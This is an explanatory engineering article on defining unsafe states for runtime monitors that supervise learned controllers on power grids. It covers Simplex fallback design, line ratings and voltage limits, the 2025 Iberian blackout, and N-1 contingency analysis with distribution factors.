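# Defining unsafe states for runtime monitors on power grids and similar networks when topology and demand change

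## Runtime monitors, fallback controllers and what their guarantee assumes

A runtime monitor is the part of a control system that checks, at every control step, whether the system is heading for a dangerous state, and hands control to a simpler, verified controller if it is. Engineers add one when they want the performance of a controller that nobody knows how to verify. On a power grid, that controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward in a simulator) to redirect flows, adjust generators or switch lines. This training improves average results but does not prove that the controller will act safely in any particular state. The monitor is meant to compensate, but it can only keep the grid out of states that somebody has marked as unsafe. Those markings go out of date because whether a state is dangerous depends on which lines are in service and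 how much power customers draw, and both change through the day.

The wider field is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on it, opens with a case from aviation. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g and the aircraft fell into a dive. Auto GCAS, a system the jets had carried for less than two years, predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The unverified controller in that case was the pilot, but the method would have been the same for a neural network, because it assumes nothing about how the controller works inside.

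### The Simplex arrangement

Much of this literature starts from the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The learned controller normally runs the system. The fallback is a simpler controller or a fixed action whose behaviour engineers have verified, and it usually performs worse. The runtime monitor decides at each step which of the two may act. Papers also call the learned controller "advanced" or "high-performance", the fallback "baseline" or "high-assurance", and the monitor a "decision module". The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance needs both a fallback and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone does not qualify.

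In the simplest version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor reads the current state and the learned controller's proposed action in each control period. It then uses a model of the system to predict the state one period ahead under that action. If the predicted state lies in a set from which the fallback can provably keep the system safe, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback's action.

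*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a stricter check that ignores the proposed action. Every Δ seconds, its monitor computes all the states the system could reach within 2Δ under any action, and it switches to the fallback if any of them is unsafe. The look-ahead must cover two periods because the monitor doesn't check again until one has passed, and the fallback then needs time to act at least once before the system leaves the safe region. Control returns to the learned controller only when the state has reached a smaller inner region, from which no action could lead out of the safe region within 2Δ. Without this margin, control could switch rapidly between the two controllers.

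*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant in which such a monitor supervises a neural controller for a small local grid. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another, which replaces advance verification of the fallback controller with checks at run time.

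Safety filters and blending schemes are alternatives to Simplex. A safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible instead of replacing it, and a blending scheme gradually shifts weight from one controller to the other. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prefer Simplex for small computers with tight deadlines, because a filter has to solve an optimisation problem online and blended controllers are hard to verify. In their work on a path-following robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. They also attribute chatter, the rapid toggling of control near a boundary, to filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex-style switching. The choice among these designs matters less for specifying a monitor, because all of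 them need a correct set of states to avoid.

### A grid with three lines

A grid's topology is the pattern of connections among its equipment. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) represents it as a graph whose nodes are buses, the points where equipment connects, and whose edges are branches (lines and transformers). A string of ones and zeros records which branches are in service. Operators change the entries by remotely opening and closing circuit breakers, and one change can shift flows across the whole network.

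Power flow is the calculation that turns topology, generation and demand into a voltage at every bus and a flow on every branch. Operators do not choose the route that power takes through an alternating-current network; it follows from the electrical properties of the lines. For a line whose impedance is mostly reactance, written x, and with voltages near their normal values, the flow is roughly

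P ≈ (θ_A − θ_B) / x

where θ_A and θ_B are the phase angles of the voltage at the two ends. Lines that run between the same two buses have the same angle difference across them, so they share the flow in inverse proportion to their reactances. Twice the reactance means half the flow.

In a simple example, two areas, A and B, are connected by three identical lines, each with a rating of 100 MW and a reactance of 0.3 per unit on a 100 MVA base. (Per-unit values are fractions of a chosen base, so 1.0 per unit of power is 100 MW here.) When A sends 180 MW to B, each line carries 60 MW, or 0.6 per unit, and the angle between the areas is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 radians, about 10 degrees. The loading ratio ρ, which is the flow on a line divided by its rating, is 0.6 on all three. If one line had a reactance of 0.6 per unit instead, it would carry 36 MW and the other two would carry 72 MW each.

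These flows depend on the network's topology as much as on demand, and the topology changes in jumps. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (Odunlami, Netto and Susuki, 2025) reviews models that combine smooth motion with sudden events. In its first worked example, a generator feeds a load over one of two identical lines. When the current passes a threshold, protection disconnects that line and the power moves to the other. The equations of motion stay the same because the lines are identical. A trip is riskier in the three-line case, because all the lines carry power together and the remaining lines immediately take on the tripped line's share.

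Grid operators know the topology only indirectly, through the positions that breakers and switches report. A program called a topology processor assembles these reports into a network model. Typically every few minutes, the state estimator computes the most likely voltages and flows from the measurements, assuming that the model is correct. If a breaker reports the wrong position, or none, the model already contains an error when the estimator starts.

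### Safe states that are already lost

The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter. In the three-line example, where the line ratings are the only limits considered, it contains every state in which some line carries more than 100 MW. All other states make up the safe set. Letting the learned controller run anywhere in the safe set would be a mistake, because from some safe states the system can no longer avoid entering the unsafe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

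The paper also derives the exact boundary for a vehicle that can accelerate or brake at no more than one unit. If d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it, the vehicle can stop in time only when v² ≤ 2d. At a distance of one unit, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 1.41. At the same distance and a speed of 1.5, the vehicle is still in the safe set, but a collision is certain.

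The recoverable set excludes such states. It contains only the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on, so it depends on the fallback as well as on the physics. The trigger set, which contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, is smaller still. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to obtain it, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step.

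To illustrate the nesting on the three lines with invented figures, suppose the transfer from A to B can climb by at most 2 MW a second. The fallback orders generators in B to take over part of the load and needs 15 seconds to halt the climb. The monitor runs every 10 seconds and looks two periods ahead. Together the lines can carry 300 MW, of which 30 MW must be left free for the climb during the fallback's 15 seconds and another 40 MW for the climb during the two periods.

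| Set | Transfer from A to B | Flow on each line |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | above 300 MW | above 100 MW |
| Safe | up to 300 MW | up to 100 MW |
| Recoverable | up to 270 MW | up to 90 MW |
| Trigger | up to 230 MW | up to about 77 MW |

At 280 MW each line carries about 93 MW and nothing exceeds its rating. If the transfer is climbing at its full rate, though, the fallback can no longer prevent an overload. (A full treatment would count the progress of the fallback's order as part of the state.)

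A recovery also has to end in a state the system can maintain. A car can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot and may have to circle instead. A grid is more like the aircraft because it has to keep supplying power, so its fallback needs an operating point it can hold. The fallback also needs actuator capacity in reserve. *Learning When to Act* (2026) places the switching threshold strictly below the point at which the fallback's command would hit the actuator's limit, so that the fallback has its full authority when it takes over.

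*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a grid monitor that checks only the unsafe set. The monitor simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would take the highest loading ratio past a threshold of about 1. On a small test grid with forced line outages, the plain learned policy survived about 50 of 200 steps on average, and its peak loading ratio averaged 1.21. With the monitor it survived 158 steps, but the peak still averaged 1.14, probably because some outages left the grid in states where no available action avoided an overload. The monitor replaced a rejected action with doing nothing, and the only other actions on its list were to open single lines. A variant with a two-level policy did much better, with an average peak of 0.85. The paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint that still contains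 placeholder text, so its numbers deserve little weight, though the explanation for the overloads does not depend on them.

### The guarantee is a conditional

What the arrangement promises can be put in one sentence:

The system never enters the unsafe set if it starts in a recoverable state, the model bounds the real system's behavior, disturbances stay within the assumed range, and the switch to the fallback controller comes in time.

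Desai and colleagues prove a version of this by reasoning from one check to the next. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if no action available to it can lead out of the protected set within 2Δ. The next check comes after at most Δ, so at least Δ of that period remains. If that check fails, the fallback acts at least once in that time. The fallback has been verified to keep the system in the protected set for ever from any state in it, so the protected set is a recoverable set in the sense above. The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller except which actions it could take.

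The design is attractive when engineers retrain the learned controller often, because the safety argument can survive the change. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, draft preprint) sets out conditions under which it survives any change of learned controller. The controller must reach the actuators only through the monitor, and a design-time certificate must cover the fallback. The monitor must also be right about the whole set of actions it would admit, which is a stronger requirement than being right about each one separately. Suppose a test wrongly admits a bad action 5% of the time. If every candidate is bad and the controller keeps proposing until one passes, the probability that a bad action gets through is 40% within ten independent tries and 92% within fifty.

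The same preprint proves a limit that applies to grids where breaker reports may be wrong. Suppose two states produce the same measurements but call for different safe decisions, for example because a line is in service in one and out in the other. A monitor that admits the useful action 90% of the time in the first state must then have at least a 90% chance of admitting an unsafe action in the second. Better software does not reduce this risk, but more measurements can if they distinguish the two states.

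Other conditions are easy to overlook because they concern the equipment around the monitor. Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimates are accurate within known bounds. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) observes that the fallback and the monitor must execute correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system voids the guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees based on a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that designers record such assumptions, including sensor quality, latency bounds and operating domain, in a contract, and that a component report a degraded status when one of them fails. For a grid monitor, the contract would have to specify the topologies and range of demand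 that the verification covered, the maximum age of the state estimates the monitor may use, and the time the fallback needs.

### Five ways to draw the boundary wrongly

A monitor can run correctly and still enforce the wrong boundary. Its unsafe set is misspecified when either that set or a recoverable set engineers derived from it does not match what is dangerous in the current network. This error can have five sources.

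1. The limits. A rating of 100 MW is itself an estimate, and it may be wrong for today's weather.
2. The contingency list. Operators commonly require the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single listed element, which is the N-1 criterion. A loss that nobody listed does not count, however likely it is.
3. The network model. If one of the three lines is out and the model still includes it, the monitor divides the transfer by three where the real network divides it by two.
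4. The disturbance range. The table above assumes a climb of at most 2 MW a second. If new demand in B makes it 4, the recoverable set ends at 240 MW and the trigger set at 160 MW, so the ordinary transfer of 180 MW already lies outside it.
5. The fallback's reach. If the generators in B are already at full output, the fallback cannot halt the climb, and states that used to be recoverable no longer are.

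Wrong limits or missing contingencies make the unsafe set wrong. If the disturbance range is wrong or the fallback controller is less capable than assumed, the unsafe set is still correct but the recoverable set is wrong. An error in the network model can make both sets wrong.

If the unsafe set is too small, the learned controller can steer into unmarked dangerous states without triggering the monitor, and there may be no sign of the mistake until a line overloads. An unsafe set that is too large makes the monitor intervene unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the fallback controller, where overestimating the region it can recover from is unsafe, and underestimating it forces premature switching and reduces performance.

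Unnecessary interventions often do more than add expense, because they may lead operators to stop using the monitor. The requirements for Auto GCAS rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Another problem on a grid is that the intervention changes the state. Suppose three lines, each with a true rating of 100 MW, carry 60 MW each, but someone has entered their rating as 55 MW by mistake. If the fallback deals with an overloaded line by opening it, it opens one of the three, and the load on the other two rises to 90 MW each. Both still exceed the false rating, so the fallback opens another, and the last line carries 180 MW, well above its true rating. Enlarging the unsafe set as a precaution therefore helps only if the fallback does no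 damage in the states where it would intervene by mistake.

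## Choosing the physical limits: line ratings and voltage bands

The simplest way to define a grid's unsafe set is to give each line a maximum flow and each bus a voltage range. Operators already keep these limits, and a monitor could reuse them, but they are only proxies. A line's maximum flow stands in for a temperature, and a voltage limit stands in for insulation damage or for the point at which a protective relay (a device that disconnects equipment when a measurement crosses a setting) will act. The accuracy of these proxies depends on the weather, how long the state lasts and where the measurement comes from.

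### What a line rating stands for

Current heats a conductor, and a hot conductor expands and sags towards whatever is below it. Aluminium that stays too hot for long also loses strength permanently. Engineers therefore choose a maximum conductor temperature and work out the current that would hold the line there. At a steady temperature, the heat entering each metre of conductor equals the heat leaving it:

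I²R + q_s = q_c + q_r

Here I is the current, R the resistance per metre, q_s the heat gained from the sun, q_c the heat carried off by the air and q_r the heat radiated away. Solving for the current gives the rating:

I_max = √((q_c + q_r − q_s) / R)

IEEE Standard 738, a widely used method for overhead lines, has formulas for each term. Take a common steel-cored aluminium conductor, 28 mm across, with a maximum temperature of 100 °C. In full sun, with the air at 40 °C and a faint breeze of 0.61 metres a second blowing across the line, each metre loses about 82 W to the air and 39 W by radiation, and gains 22 W from the sun. Its resistance at 100 °C is 0.0000939 ohms per metre, so the rating comes to about 1,030 A. The same formulas give these ratings in other weather, with the sun unchanged:

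| Air temperature | Still air | Wind 0.61 m/s | Wind 1.22 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 790 A | 1,030 A | 1,190 A |
| 20 °C | 960 A | 1,200 A | 1,390 A |

Doubling a barely noticeable wind increases a line's capacity about as much as cooling the air by 20 degrees. If the wind stops completely on a hot day, the line loses almost a quarter of its rating.

Utilities differ in how much of this they track. A static rating is a single number for the whole year, calculated for unfavourable weather. Seasonal ratings differ between summer and winter. An ambient-adjusted rating follows the forecast air temperature but usually keeps a fixed assumption about wind. A dynamic rating also uses the wind and sun, or sensors that measure the conductor's temperature or sag. For a line with a static rating of 1,030 A, an ambient-adjusted rating would be 1,200 A on a 20 °C day. That would be too high in calm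 air, when the true limit is 960 A.

Suppose the 100 MW ratings in the three-line network assume 40 °C and that faint breeze. If the wind dies, the true limit falls to about 77 MW per line. Each line carries that much at the edge of the trigger set calculated earlier, so the lower limit removes the whole allowance for delay and the fallback's response, even if the transfer stays the same. Because heating depends on current, a fixed megawatt rating can also be too high when voltage drops. At 5% below normal voltage, the same power needs about 5% more current and produces about 11% more heat.

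### Order 881 and the ratings a monitor will receive

In the United States, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), Order 881 of the federal energy regulator FERC, requires utilities to use ambient-adjusted ratings on the lines over which they provide transmission service. FERC defines these as ratings that apply for no more than an hour and reflect an up-to-date temperature forecast. The order also covers emergency ratings, which allow a higher flow for a limited time.

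The original compliance date was July 2025, but FERC has granted long extensions. RTO Insider's *FERC Gives MISO 3 More Years on Ambient-Adjusted Ratings* reports almost three more years for MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, and RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Implementation Delay for ISO-NE Order 881 Compliance* reports 17 more months for New England. FERC's *Order accepting motion for extension* (2025) says that California's operator could already receive hourly ratings in its control-room system but wanted to coordinate the remaining software changes with two market projects.

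*Smart budgeting can keep utilities ahead of FERC 881 compliance curve*, from the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, lists the resulting deadlines, barring further extensions. New York's was April 2026. SPP, in the central states, has until September 2026, California and New England until December 2026, and MISO and PJM (the large mid-Atlantic operator) until December 2028. Monitors in neighbouring regions may therefore use different kinds of rating for the next two years. A specification has to state which kind it uses, how old a value may be, and which cautious value replaces it when the hourly feed stops.

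### Why time belongs in the limit

A conductor takes time to heat up. Outside the steady state, the difference between heat gained and heat lost changes its temperature T:

C × dT/dt = I²R + q_s − q_c − q_r

C is the heat needed to warm one metre of conductor by one degree, about 1,300 joules for the conductor above. If the flow on this line jumps from 60% to 120% of its rating, in 40 °C air and the faint breeze, the conductor starts at about 68 °C, passes 100 °C after roughly ten minutes and would eventually settle near 123 °C. Short-term emergency ratings use that delay. An operator may accept 120% for five minutes while generators adjust, but not for an hour. The delay depends on the load before the jump. A line already at 95% of its rating would pass 100 °C in a little over two minutes.

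The loading ratio ρ leaves this out because it reflects only the present flow, but it is the usual measure of danger in research on learned grid controllers, much of which uses the Grid2Op simulator. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural controller on a 14-substation network in Grid2Op and compressed it into a decision tree. They collected training examples from states where some line had ρ above 0.85 and placed the region for active intervention near 0.9. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the neural controller. In one of the episodes it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line's ρ above 1.2. Grid2Op does not count this as a failure, since it disconnects a line only when an overload persists.

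A monitor with a fixed threshold of 0.98 or 1.0 would have classified that episode differently, and intervening might have been wrong, depending on how long the overload lasted and how hot the line already was. For example, suppose two lines of the type calculated above are both at 40 °C. One has jumped from a loading of 0.6 to 1.2 in a faint breeze, and after five minutes its conductor is at about 87 °C. The other has carried 0.97 since the wind died and is heading for more than 120 °C. A threshold of 0.98 flags the first line, which is still cool enough, and misses the second, which is overheating. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.98 doesn't help much, because it reserves only 2 MW on a 100 MW line, while the loss of wind removes 23 MW.

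The current at which protection disconnects a line is separate from the line's ratings. Under the main criterion of the North American reliability standard PRC-023, owners must set load-responsive line relays so that they do not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal four-hour rating. A line can therefore get hot enough to sag dangerously without its relay disconnecting it. Other equipment in the same circuit may have a lower setting. A monitor meant to prevent cascading disconnections needs the relay settings as well as the ratings.

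Including duration also means that the state must contain more than flows, because the same flow can be acceptable in the first minute and unacceptable in the twelfth. The designer has to add either the estimated conductor temperature or a clock that starts when the overload begins. Dmitruka and Freivalds's controller receives such a clock as the number of steps left before Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line. A monitor for the same network would need it too, and the fallback would have to be verified for the clock's possible values.

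### Voltage bands and the settings above them

Voltage has both an upper and a lower limit. Low voltage raises currents and can lead to collapse, especially after a change in the type of load. High voltage stresses insulation and causes relays to disconnect plants.

Voltage depends mostly on reactive power, the part of an alternating flow that passes back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing net work, measured in Mvar. Supplying reactive power at a bus raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line's capacitance supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, while its reactance absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore tends to supply more than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up. Operators can counter this with shunt reactors, which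 are large coils that absorb reactive power, or with generators and electronic devices that adjust their absorption automatically.

An upper voltage limit can be set at any of three values. The first is the top of the operating band, the range in which the operator tries to keep the network. The second is the equipment limit, which is the voltage that insulation can withstand, often for a stated time. The third is the trip setting, the voltage at which a plant's relay disconnects it, either at once or after a delay. The gap between the top of the operating band and the lowest trip setting has to be larger than the voltage rise caused by the next event on the network. If it is too small, one disconnection can cause another even though the operator had kept the voltage within the band.

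Spain had very little room between its upper voltage limit and the voltages at which generators could disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* contrasts the harmonised European range of 380 to 420 kV on the 400 kV network with Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, which left a margin of 0 to 5 kV. An upper limit of 420 kV would have left 15 to 20 kV.

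Sources agree that Spain's upper voltage limit was 435 kV but disagree about when the grid could operate up to it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the media briefing on the investigation by Europe's association of transmission operators, gives upper limits of 435 kV for Spain and 420 kV for Portugal. A note adds that the Spanish values may occur "on occasion", as the Spanish regulator confirmed. Power Magazine describes 435 kV as a limit for transient conditions. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, interprets the regulator's position as allowing continuous operation at up to 435 kV. Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies with power plants in Spain, paid for that review, so it calls for some caution. A monitor's designer would have had to resolve this disagreement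 to decide whether the limit also needed a maximum duration.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Voltages in Spain had been varying more than usual since about 9:00 that morning. Shortly after 10:30, part of the 400 kV network briefly approached 435 kV but did not exceed it, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. EPRI says fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025.

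Two episodes of oscillation in power, voltage and frequency followed. The first, at 12:03, came from power-electronic converters and mainly affected Iberia. The second, at 12:19, was a slower swing between distant parts of the European grid. Operators reduced exports to France, reconnected lines inside Spain and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France. These actions damped the oscillations, but they also spread less power over more lines, and voltages rose. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors during the low-voltage phases of the swings.

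At 12:32:00 the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and the oscillations had subsided. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their active power, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98, where the ratio of reactive to active power is about 0.203, the 500 MW cut removed roughly 100 Mvar of absorption from a network whose voltage was already rising. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar generation was lost in the same minute, and the net load of the distribution grids rose by about 317 MW, perhaps partly because rooftop solar had disconnected.

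Then larger plants began to trip:

| Time | Event | Voltage on the 400 kV network |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects; 355 MW lost | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect; 727 MW lost | 435.4 kV |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect; 928 MW lost | above 435 kV |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Losing them raised the voltage at other plants, as did each later disconnection of an absorbing plant. Modern Power Systems reports that the 435.4 kV reading may already have included the effect of the trip because of how the instruments calculate and time-stamp values. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) notes that the cause of most of the disconnections after Badajoz remains unknown.

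At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France opened two seconds later, and the direct-current link followed at 12:33:24. Digital Substation reports a lost load of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Full restoration took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Both countries' automatic defence plans worked as designed and disconnected load, which is the right response when generation is short and frequency is falling. But the cascade came from high voltage, and EPRI thinks that disconnecting load may have made the overvoltage worse. Load shedding is a verified fallback in the ordinary sense, but here it acted in a state nobody had designed it for. According to Power Magazine, the panel also found in simulations that more inertia (the stored energy of heavy rotating machines, which slows changes in frequency)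 would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

### Many causes, and an argument about them

The expert panel found no single cause. Its simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but several factors had reduced those reserves. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage because Spanish rules did not require them to. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British research centre UKERC, notes that they were capable of doing so. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive output less than 75% of the time. Only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch the rest in by hand.

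Protection settings made this worse. Some plants had overvoltage relays set to trip at voltages where the rules required the plants to stay connected. Some tripped instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. T&D World reports at least ten disconnections that did not meet the requirements. Small solar systems also disconnected, and control room operators could not see them individually.

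The responsible parties still disagree about how much each factor contributed. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, said that it "did not fail" and that nothing in the findings attributes the blackout to its conduct, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). EPRI's review puts more emphasis on the operator's side of voltage control, including more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The panel had no mandate to assign liability. For designing a monitor, it matters more that each of these weaknesses reduced the same voltage margin and that no party saw all of them.

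The panel's voluntary recommendations address most of the list. The panel wants Spain to keep voltage between 380 and 420 kV, generators to control voltage wherever possible, and shunt reactors to switch automatically. Rapid changes in output should be smoother, and operators should be able to see their remaining reactive reserve in real time. Owners and operators should check trip thresholds and delays, new small solar systems should ride through high voltage, and defence plans should cover fast voltage rises. The panel also asks for a routine check after every unexpected disconnection. These checks take little effort and are useful for a monitor, because an unexplained trip is often the first evidence that a relay's real setting differs from the recorded one.

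### The limit a monitor would have needed

A monitor with a 435 kV limit on the Spanish network would not have intervened before the cascade was under way. A 420 kV limit would have worked better in the morning, when EPRI finds voltages above the normal range at several places, and might have led operators to connect more equipment. The Granada reading would still not have triggered an alarm, because the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped.

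The relay that acted was on the other side of that transformer, which connects the 400 kV network to a 220 kV network serving several plants. An invented example shows how the two sides can differ. At the nominal ratio, 417.9 kV on the upper side corresponds to about 230 kV on the lower side. If the transformer's tap, which adjusts the ratio, is set to give 5% more, the lower side is at 241 kV, almost 10% above nominal, while the upper side is less than 5% above. A relay set at 240 kV would then open while the control-room display showed a normal voltage.

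A rule that counts only long violations would also have failed. According to the panel's chapter on incident classification, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The European classification counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so under that classification the most severe European blackout in over 20 years included no high-voltage violation in Spain. The 30-second rule is meant for reporting incidents and may be sensible there, but a monitor that used it would have missed this overvoltage.

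Albustami and Taha propose a limit that fits the mechanism better. Their method takes a list of possible next events, such as a plant trip, a fall in output or a line switching, and computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the time that relay needs to act. A state counts as dangerous if any listed event would keep the voltage at a relay above its setting long enough to trip it. The method then predicts which further relays would trip and searches for the lowest-cost fast change in reactive power that would prevent this. If a relay's setting or measurement is missing, the method uses bounds, and if these are too wide, it does not classify the plant as safe.

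In simulations on four benchmark networks and a 2,000-bus system, the method flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relay's time window, and no plant it classified as safe tripped within that window. This is good evidence that the calculation works when the model is right, but weaker evidence about Spain, because the 2,000-bus system reproduces the mechanism of the blackout and not the actual Spanish network. The method also needs the relay settings, tap positions and plant-side voltages that were wrong, missing or not visible to the operator on the day of the blackout. A cautious designer would assume the lowest plausible setting for each unknown relay, accept a smaller trigger set and enlarge it as owners supply the data.

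Even with the right voltage limit, a monitor would also have needed to track how much reactive power fast equipment could still absorb. Nineteen seconds passed between the trips at Granada and Badajoz, and about two more until over 2.5 GW was lost. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise. A voltage of 418 kV may be recoverable if plenty of automatic absorption capacity remains, but not if none does. EPRI similarly calls limits on voltage magnitude alone insufficient for a grid with fast markets and many inverters.

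Such a monitor could not have vetoed a relay at Granada, but it could have checked the reconnection of lines and the cut in exports, which are the kinds of actions a learned grid controller would propose. Both actions reduced the oscillations. A monitor whose unsafe set covered only oscillations and line loading would have approved them, because the harm appeared in a quantity it did not check.

### Water and mobile networks

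Water networks need similar limits, though their variables change more slowly. The *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, published by a board of Great Lakes and Upper Mississippi states, call for at least 20 psi (about 140 kPa) at ground level everywhere in the distribution system under all flow conditions, and at least 35 psi in normal operation. As with voltage, there is an operating band above a safety limit. Below 20 psi the concern is contamination, because dirty water can enter through leaks when the pressure inside a pipe falls below the pressure outside. A sensor at the pumping station may miss low pressure at the top of a distant hill.

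Tank level is more like conductor temperature, because it accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow. If a tank holds 500 cubic metres above its fire reserve and demand exceeds supply by 100 cubic metres an hour, the operator has five hours before the level reaches the reserve. If the shortfall is 250 cubic metres an hour, the operator has two hours. A fixed minimum level is therefore a poor trigger unless the designer has sized it for the largest shortfall and the longest pump repair.

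In mobile networks, most limits are service commitments, such as a maximum delay or a minimum data rate, and the operator decides how large a breach counts as unsafe. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews networks in which several automatic controllers act on the same equipment. One may raise capacity while another switches equipment off to save energy, and both can stay within their own limits while the service degrades. Existing safeguards often suppress an action by a fixed rule or undo a change after performance has dropped. Undoing a change is tolerable when the harm is a few seconds of poor reception, but it would have been useless in Spain at 12:33. Belter and Głąbowski propose attaching to each decision the assumptions it depends on and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. For a grid monitor, those assumptions would include the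 rating in force, the tap position and the relay setting behind each limit.

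## Adding contingencies: the N-1 criterion as a definition of unsafe

On their own, line ratings and voltage limits constrain only the network's current state. The N-1 criterion, where N stands for all the elements in service, also requires every limit to hold after the loss of any single listed element. These listed losses are called contingencies and are typically the trip of a line, a transformer or a generator.

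On the three-line network, the ratings alone allow a transfer of 300 MW. If one line trips, the other two must carry the whole transfer, so the N-1 limit is 200 MW. At 240 MW each line carries only 80 MW, but the state is unsafe under N-1 because a trip would put 120 MW on each remaining line. The usual transfer of 180 MW meets the criterion because each remaining line would carry 90 MW after a trip.

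The unsafe set now depends on a chosen list of contingencies and a network model, as well as on limits. Suppose two of the three lines hang on the same towers. If the list includes only single-line outages, the transfer limit is 200 MW. If the operator adds the loss of a shared tower, one line has to carry the whole transfer and the limit drops to 100 MW. The network model is needed to estimate the flows that would follow an outage, because they can't be measured before it happens.

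*On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (Balu, Bertram and colleagues, 1992) traces this control-room practice to the aftermath of the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Before then, planners built networks strong enough to withstand any disturbance they considered credible. American Electric Power's network, which was built this way, lost 14 high-voltage lines and three switching stations to five simultaneous tornadoes in 1974, and no customer lost supply. Such networks became too expensive, so operators now have to check which losses the grid could withstand in its present condition.

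### Calculating the flow after an outage

The check requires the flow on every line after every listed loss. A full power-flow calculation for each case is slow, so many programs start from the linear approximation used earlier for parallel lines. They then calculate the flows mostly from two kinds of fixed fraction.

A power transfer distribution factor (PTDF) is the fraction of a transfer between two buses that flows on a given line. For a transfer from A to B, it is 1/3 on each of the three lines. A line outage distribution factor (LODF) is the fraction of a line's flow that moves to another line when the first one opens. If line k opens, the new flow on line l is

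f_l (after) = f_l + LODF(l,k) × f_k

With three identical lines, the LODF is 1/2 because the remaining two split the lost flow equally. At a total flow of 180 MW, each then carries 60 + ½ × 60 = 90 MW.

LODFs follow from PTDFs by a small trick. Leave line k in the model, and add an imaginary transfer Δ between its two ends, just large enough for line k to carry exactly Δ. The line then takes away precisely what the imaginary transfer puts in, so the rest of the network behaves as if the line were gone. Line k carried f_k to begin with and picks up a share PTDF(k,k) of the imaginary transfer, which gives f_k + PTDF(k,k) × Δ = Δ, or

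Δ = f_k / (1 − PTDF(k,k))

Line l picks up PTDF(l,k) × Δ, where PTDF(l,k) is the share of a transfer between the ends of line k that flows on line l. Therefore

LODF(l,k) = PTDF(l,k) / (1 − PTDF(k,k))

For the three lines this is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, as expected. If line k is the only link between two parts of the network, PTDF(k,k) is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so the program has to treat that outage separately.

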